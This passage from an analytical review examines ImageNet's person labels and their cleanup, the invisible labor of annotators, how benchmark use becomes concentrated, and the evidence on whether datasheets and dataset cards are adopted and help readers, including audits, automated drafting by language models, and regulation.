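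How serious this is depends on the category. Workers can reasonably identify Burmese cats at a glance, though perhaps not if they have never seen one, but they can't identify philanthropists that way. ImageNet's creators knew that some concepts were harder than others, and their procedure required more agreement among workers for the harder ones. But it treated disagreement as error to be resolved by voting, when it might have been a sign that the concept was not visual at all.

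Some of the paper's examples concern how images were collected. ImageNet's pictures of trout often show an angler's prize catch, and its pictures of lobsters often show them served as food. This slant came from what people photograph and what search engines return, not from mistakes by the workers who approved the pictures. Smits and Wevers (2021), in *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, similarly found that the creators of six benchmark datasets, including ImageNet, chose categories in a way that depended heavily on which images they could download and which categories words could describe unambiguously.

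### The creators' cleanup and its limits

ImageNet's creators provided the best test of the claim about meaning. Five days after ImageNet Roulette appeared in 2019, they removed about half of the pictures of people from their site. Yang and colleagues then described their review of all 2,832 person categories. In 2009 the team had dropped only those marked as offensive or derogatory in WordNet. This time 12 graduate students flagged any label that was offensive, such as a slur, or "sensitive", such as one for a religion or sexual orientation. They flagged 1,593 categories, containing 600,040 images.

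The team next asked whether the remaining 1,239 labels were "imageable", meaning that the word easily brings a picture to mind. Only 158 passed. By the creators' own standard, about 87% of the inoffensive person labels described things a photograph can't reliably show. This result strongly supports Hanna and colleagues' argument as it applies to labels for people. It is not evidence about the other 19,000 or so categories, which the creators did not test this way.

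The cleaned version came out in 2021. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found 25,593 images from the deleted categories still in the dataset under other labels. Some of the label changes were harmless, such as "songstress" to "singer", but pictures from "cover girl" were now under "G-string". The 158 surviving categories include "friend" and "stranger", which describe relationships that a photograph can't show. Every image labeled "rapper" showed a Black man. The dataset also contained graphic pictures of childbirth and pictures of thousands of identifiable people, including children, who had never agreed to appear in it.

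The graduate students used the two criteria above to judge labels, not images, which may be why upsetting pictures remained under innocent words such as "birth". Luccioni and Crawford are therefore not quite right that the students judged whether images were offensive, or that the creators never defined "safe". Yang and colleagues had also warned that a safe label was not necessarily one that anybody could, or should, infer from a picture. Luccioni and Crawford go further and reject any labeling of human identity from photographs. Their objection is persuasive for a label such as "stranger", but rather less so for "baseball player".

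The cleanup has apparently had little effect on practice. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models in a popular software library and found only one that used the cleaned version, although 20 of them dated from after its release. The others used the 2011 version, companies' private variants or a reduced version. The sample is smaller than it looks, because the 65 models belong to 14 families and the 20 recent ones to only five. Still, one family in five is a poor result, and it is some of the better evidence for naturalization. People speak of "ImageNet" as one fixed thing while using several versions of it. (Habit need not be the whole explanation, since a developer who wants to compare a new model with older ones has a reason to keep the old data.)

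In 2022 ImageNet's creators released a copy of the competition images with the faces obscured. They had found at least one face in 17% of the pictures. Models lost very little accuracy on the obscured version, which suggests that protecting privacy doesn't always make a dataset much less useful.

### The annotators

Finally, Hanna and colleagues find that ImageNet's creators made annotators' labor invisible. Li called the Mechanical Turk workers a "Godsend", and the creators described them as heroes. But the creators did not report what they paid, which countries supplied the most workers, or anything about who the workers were.

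In a set of slides from 2010, ImageNet's creators asked whether they were "exploiting chained prisoners", beside a cartoon of a convict with a ball and chain. They answered with survey figures showing that most workers did such tasks on top of a full-time job and that most earned less than $100 a week. The joke was in poor taste, but it raised the question of exploitation in front of an audience. The slides described the workers as a group but gave no information about them as individuals.

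That omission is common. Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton's *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021) studied 113 computer vision datasets through the 114 publications that introduced them, recording 95 variables for each. Of the 63 datasets that used human annotation, only five came with information on annotators' demographics and four with information on their pay.

From a looser reading of the same publications, Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that creators value efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over an acknowledged point of view, and work on models over work on data. These conclusions depend much more on the reader's interpretation than the counts do, so the counts are stronger support for the claim about labor. The researchers say that their own backgrounds shaped their reading, but they give no statistic for how often two of them coded a text the same way. The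 counts show what creators left out, but not why, and a page limit or a journal's conventions might explain some of the omissions.

For a 2020 study, Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang did fieldwork at two annotation companies. They found that clients and managers largely imposed the categories, leaving annotators little room for interpretation. If this holds more widely, reporting annotators' demographics would help less than one might expect, because clients and managers make the important choices.

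### How benchmarks gain authority

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, approached the question of authority by counting. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website where researchers and software recorded which papers used which datasets. For each task, such as face recognition, they measured how unevenly papers spread their use across datasets, with the Gini coefficient that economists use for income. If dataset *i* has *x*ᵢ uses, and the average over *n* datasets is *x̄*, then

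G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*),

which they multiply by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task stood at 0.60. With five datasets, that would mean 68 of every 100 uses going to one of them and eight to each of the others. After allowing for the size and age of each task, their model puts the rise from 2015 to 2020 at 0.113. The trend was weaker in language processing, where even its direction varied with the choice of model.

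They also found that researchers often borrow datasets made for other tasks. In the median task, 57.8% of the papers counted did so, and in computer vision the figure was 71.9%. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for it. Yet 62.5% of the different datasets in the median task had been made for that task, so communities create many datasets of their own but mostly don't use them.

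Koch and colleagues counted 43,140 dataset uses across the whole site, though one paper may account for several. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of these uses. The study credited each dataset to the institution of its paper's last author, which simplifies joint work. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets had funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government.

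The counts support the claim that a few datasets work as shared infrastructure, and show that a few institutions supply much of it. They can't show naturalization, because a researcher may deliberately pick a famous benchmark to make results comparable. Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is healthy and that only rich institutions can afford certain kinds of data. They recommend rewarding work on datasets, and their paper won a best paper award in a conference track set up for such work, according to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). They also recommend funding less wealthy institutions to make datasets. But their own figures suggest that supply is not the main obstacle, and new datasets from these institutions could easily go unused as well.

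## How far datasheets have been adopted and whether they work

Researchers have proposed documentation formats faster than they have tested them. A literature review by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) covers 37 proposed methods for documenting AI data, models and systems, but only 21 empirical studies of documentation in practice. There is even less evidence on datasheets themselves. It includes one small experiment with people who read a datasheet, one set of interviews with people who answered the datasheet questions, and several audits of dataset pages, though most of those pages use another format.

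### An experiment with readers

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps people who are new to a dataset. The 23 participants were mostly working engineers and students, with an average of three and a half years of experience. All received 171 photographs of faces and the same brief from a fictional chain of jewelry stores, which wanted to detect faces in its shops and later recognize repeat offenders and suspicious behavior. Boyd had deliberately skewed the selection of photographs, so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% White people.

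Boyd gave a datasheet to 11 randomly chosen participants. All participants then thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning what to do. Boyd interviewed them afterward, asking first about the plan and its limits, and only at the end about ethical or legal issues.

| When a participant first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11) | Without one (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
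| In the interview, before the ethics question | 1 | 3 |
| After the ethics question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The one person who never raised an issue was also the only one who had a datasheet and did not read it. The result favors datasheets, but the numbers are small. If datasheets made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap this large in their favor about 15% of the time. Boyd writes in the summary that people with datasheets noticed issues "earlier", which can only mean at an earlier stage of the session, because Boyd found the moment of recognition too hard to pin down to report times.

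By the end of the interview, all 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one issue. They evidently knew about such problems but had not all thought to mention them, so a manager might get part of the benefit just by asking. A question supplies no facts about the data, though. Participants with a datasheet relied on it heavily to work out the details of a problem, and the four who considered looking for a different dataset all had one. (One person without a datasheet considered stopping the project altogether.)

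The setting may also have helped. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about race and policing. Participants were also paid for an hour in which they had little else to read. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) assert in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that dataset users seldom use datasheets because the answers are open-ended and contain no measure of quality, but they give no usage figures. In Boyd's study, 10 of the 11 participants opened the datasheet, although three remarked on its length and looked at something else before returning to it. This shows that people will read a datasheet when they are given one, but not that they will look for one when they have a deadline to meet.

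### Interviews with writers

Another argument for datasheets is that writing one is meant to make a dataset's creators reflect on their choices. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. They interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, asked them to answer the full list of datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and then interviewed them again. Two of the researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had also coauthored "Datasheets for Datasets".

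The practitioners thought documentation was useful, mainly for finding datasets and helping new colleagues get started. But they were more concerned with whether they had approval to use a dataset than whether they should use it. They did not connect the questions with responsible AI, even though the list covers consent, fairness and crowdworkers' pay. Many also struggled to judge how much detail to give or what an outsider would need to know, and when they didn't know an answer, they usually didn't ask a colleague.

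This casts some doubt on the idea that the questions prompt reflection by themselves. Heger and colleagues say that their study is not an evaluation of datasheets, which is fair, because they gave participants every question at once in a Word document, left out the guidance on when to answer each, and asked about datasets that already existed, when it was too late to change how they were made. Still, many employees would probably also get the questions late and all at once. Heger and colleagues recommend telling datasheet writers more plainly how a feature of a dataset could cause harm, and adding explicit prompts to think about it.

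### What dataset pages leave out

Audits can cover far more cases than interviews, but they cover only what people published. The largest audits are of dataset cards on Hugging Face, which contain some of the same information as datasheets. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the platform in March 2023. About 58% had a card, but nearly half of those cards were empty. The 7,433 datasets with non-empty cards accounted for 95% of downloads.

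Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had something in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or well-staffed projects may be better at both writing documentation and attracting users. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

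The platform has since grown. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, counted just over a million datasets created by early September 2026, of which 71% had a card. They checked only that the file existed, so part of the rise from 58% may be empty files. Kapitsaki (2026), in *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain*, examined the contents of 11,682 popular cards. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, 3.47% of those cards described their source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. This audit and the earlier one chose and coded their cards differently, so the results don't establish a decline since 2023, but they give no sign that the neglected sections have improved.

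In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first released in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the pages of 25 popular datasets from each of four repositories against a list based largely on Gebru and colleagues' questions. Of the 100 pages, 95 described tasks the data had already been used for and 62 recommended uses, but only two named a use to avoid. Of the 38 datasets about people, only two had any information on consent, and none had an analysis of the dataset's possible impact on those people.

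Rondina and colleagues read only the page where a user downloads the data, which was sensible for finding out what a hurried user sees, but some of the missing answers may be in a paper elsewhere. They also found that people tend to fill in the fields on a repository's form. Every page on OpenML and the UCI repository gave a license, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. A form isn't enough for the harder questions, however, since most writers omit the biases and limitations section in Hugging Face's recommended template.

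Some datasets have full datasheets, including SA-1B, Meta's large image collection. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) studied ten such datasheets and ten model cards, which they sought out as good examples. They found plenty that a software engineer could use, but also repetition and uneven detail. Their sample can't show how common such datasheets are, because they searched among papers that cite the original proposal.

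A datasheet is also little help to someone who doesn't know which datasets went into a model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) covers machine-readable component lists for roughly 98,000 models, and only 39% of these lists include any information about datasets.

### The dispute over automation

The practitioners Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted software to fill in as much of the documentation as possible and keep it current. Gebru and colleagues had rejected automation because it would let dataset creators skip the thinking. The practitioners answered by hand and still missed the ethical point of the questions, which weakens that objection a little but doesn't show that automation would do better.

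Language models can now draft the answers, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, measured how well. They collected 2,541 sets of documents, each with a research paper, its code repository and its Hugging Face page, and used several models to produce a reference card from each set. Human experts checked samples of the material. Zhang and colleagues then had ten models write the same card from the paper alone. On average, the drafts covered more than 70% of the reference content in fields such as basic details and performance, but less than half in fields such as ethics and maintenance. Cards for datasets were worse than cards for models, because papers tend to treat datasets as secondary.

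The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, filled in about 70% of the dataset card fields it should have. This score may be biased, because the same model had selected the evidence for the reference cards and a related model was one of the three judges of quality. All ten models tested were small or cheap by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones would presumably miss fewer fields.

Zhang and colleagues mostly attribute the blank fields to sparse sources, but by their own estimate the amount of information in the reference card explains only 31% of the variation in completeness. Giving a model the repository and web page as well barely improved its scores, and they take this as a sign that models miss facts scattered through long documents. Better models can fix that problem. But if nobody recorded whether the people in a photograph were asked for permission, no model can find out from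 the paper, and it would be better to leave the field blank than to fill it with a plausible guess.

Zhang and colleagues want people to treat such cards as drafts for a human to check. Appel (2025), in the literature review *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, prefers interactive tools that help a person write, arguing that full automation often introduces errors. Appel would still accept an automatic card if the alternative were no card at all. This seems reasonable for old datasets whose creators have moved on. For a new dataset, the creators are still there to ask, so Gebru and colleagues' objection mostly still applies.

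Winata and colleagues propose automating the reading of dataset papers. Their rubric has ten criteria, such as the source of the data and the quality checks on it, and either a language model or a human reviewer can use it to score a paper. They object that datasheets describe a dataset without measuring its quality. This is true, but datasheets were never meant to produce a score. The list of sections they criticize, which has a separate legal and ethical group, is also closer to the 2018 draft than to the final version.

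### Companies, conferences and laws

Companies have tended to adapt the datasheet rather than adopt it unchanged. At Google, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed the data card, which they describe in *Data Cards* (2022). Its template splits answers into small labeled fields, and some, such as the type of organization that owns the data, offer a list of options. This is quicker to fill in and scan than 50 open questions, but it leaves less room for an awkward explanation. Heger and colleagues were also preparing a revised template based on their interviews.

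Few current rules on dataset documentation require a datasheet as Gebru and colleagues define it. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021.

| Rule | What it asks for | Relation to the datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS datasets track, from 2021 | Documentation, a public address and a license | Recommends the datasheet as one of several formats |
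| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | Metadata in a format called Croissant | Shares the aim |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Technical documentation for high-risk systems | Uses the word "datasheets" but does not prescribe the questions |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | A public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | Shares the aim |
| California's AB 2013 | A public summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system | Shares the aim |

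Croissant is a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 426 of the 497 papers in the 2025 track (85.7%) had a retrievable Croissant file, a far better result than any in the audits of voluntary cards. But a Croissant file is easier to produce, since platforms such as Hugging Face can generate much of it automatically, and having one is weak evidence of how carefully anyone considered consent. Some papers supply a datasheet, a dataset card and Croissant metadata together, as *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) does for a dataset that tests the advice language models give.

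According to Winata and colleagues, two other large machine learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, required neither a datasheet nor a checklist for dataset papers as of mid-2025, and the main computer vision conferences did not promote them either. A standard may eventually follow. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) draws on a preliminary draft from September 2025 that contains a template for documenting datasets.

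The provision of the EU AI Act that mentions datasheets is not yet in effect. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that lawmakers have postponed the documentation duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it since August 2026. Free, open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties but not from this one. So far, only 211 of about 731,000 dataset cards on Hugging Face mention the Act in a relevant way, though many of those datasets may fall outside it, and creators can meet its requirements without naming it.

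California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to disclose details such as the sources of their data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when they collected it. Developers do not have to say whether people consented or which uses to avoid.

### LAION-5B and the largest developers

The nonprofit LAION wrote a datasheet for its dataset LAION-5B, but this did not keep links to illegal images out of the dataset. LAION released the collection of 5.85 billion links to captioned images in 2022 and answered the datasheet questions in an appendix to the paper. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the links led to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

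Datasheets include a question about offensive content, but creators can answer only from what they know. Thiel found the images by comparing them with databases of known abuse material, a check that the datasheet questions do not require. An outsider could do this because LAION had published its links. If a company keeps its training data private, outsiders have to rely on what it discloses.

Most major AI developers disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scored major developers on 100 points of disclosure. They averaged about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had changed some of the criteria in between. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, but IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose a great deal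 if it wants to.

### Good datasheets and ordinary ones

The experiment and the audits reach different conclusions, probably because they concern different documents. Boyd wrote the datasheet used in the experiment and made it franker than most, acknowledging that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly White and male, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to have them published.

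Four of the seven participants who raised an issue unprompted did so while reading the datasheet. Two were reading the answer about consent, and the other two were reading about where the images came from and how the creators had selected them. The audits find the same two topics missing, consent from 36 of the 38 datasets about people and source data from more than 96% of popular cards.

Readers seem to benefit from the kind of datasheet that dataset creators seldom write. An engineer who opens an ordinary dataset page will learn how many examples the dataset has and how others have used them, but will find nothing about the issues that made Boyd's participants stop and object. A conspicuous blank under "consent" might also alert a reader, but Boyd did not test a datasheet with those answers left out.
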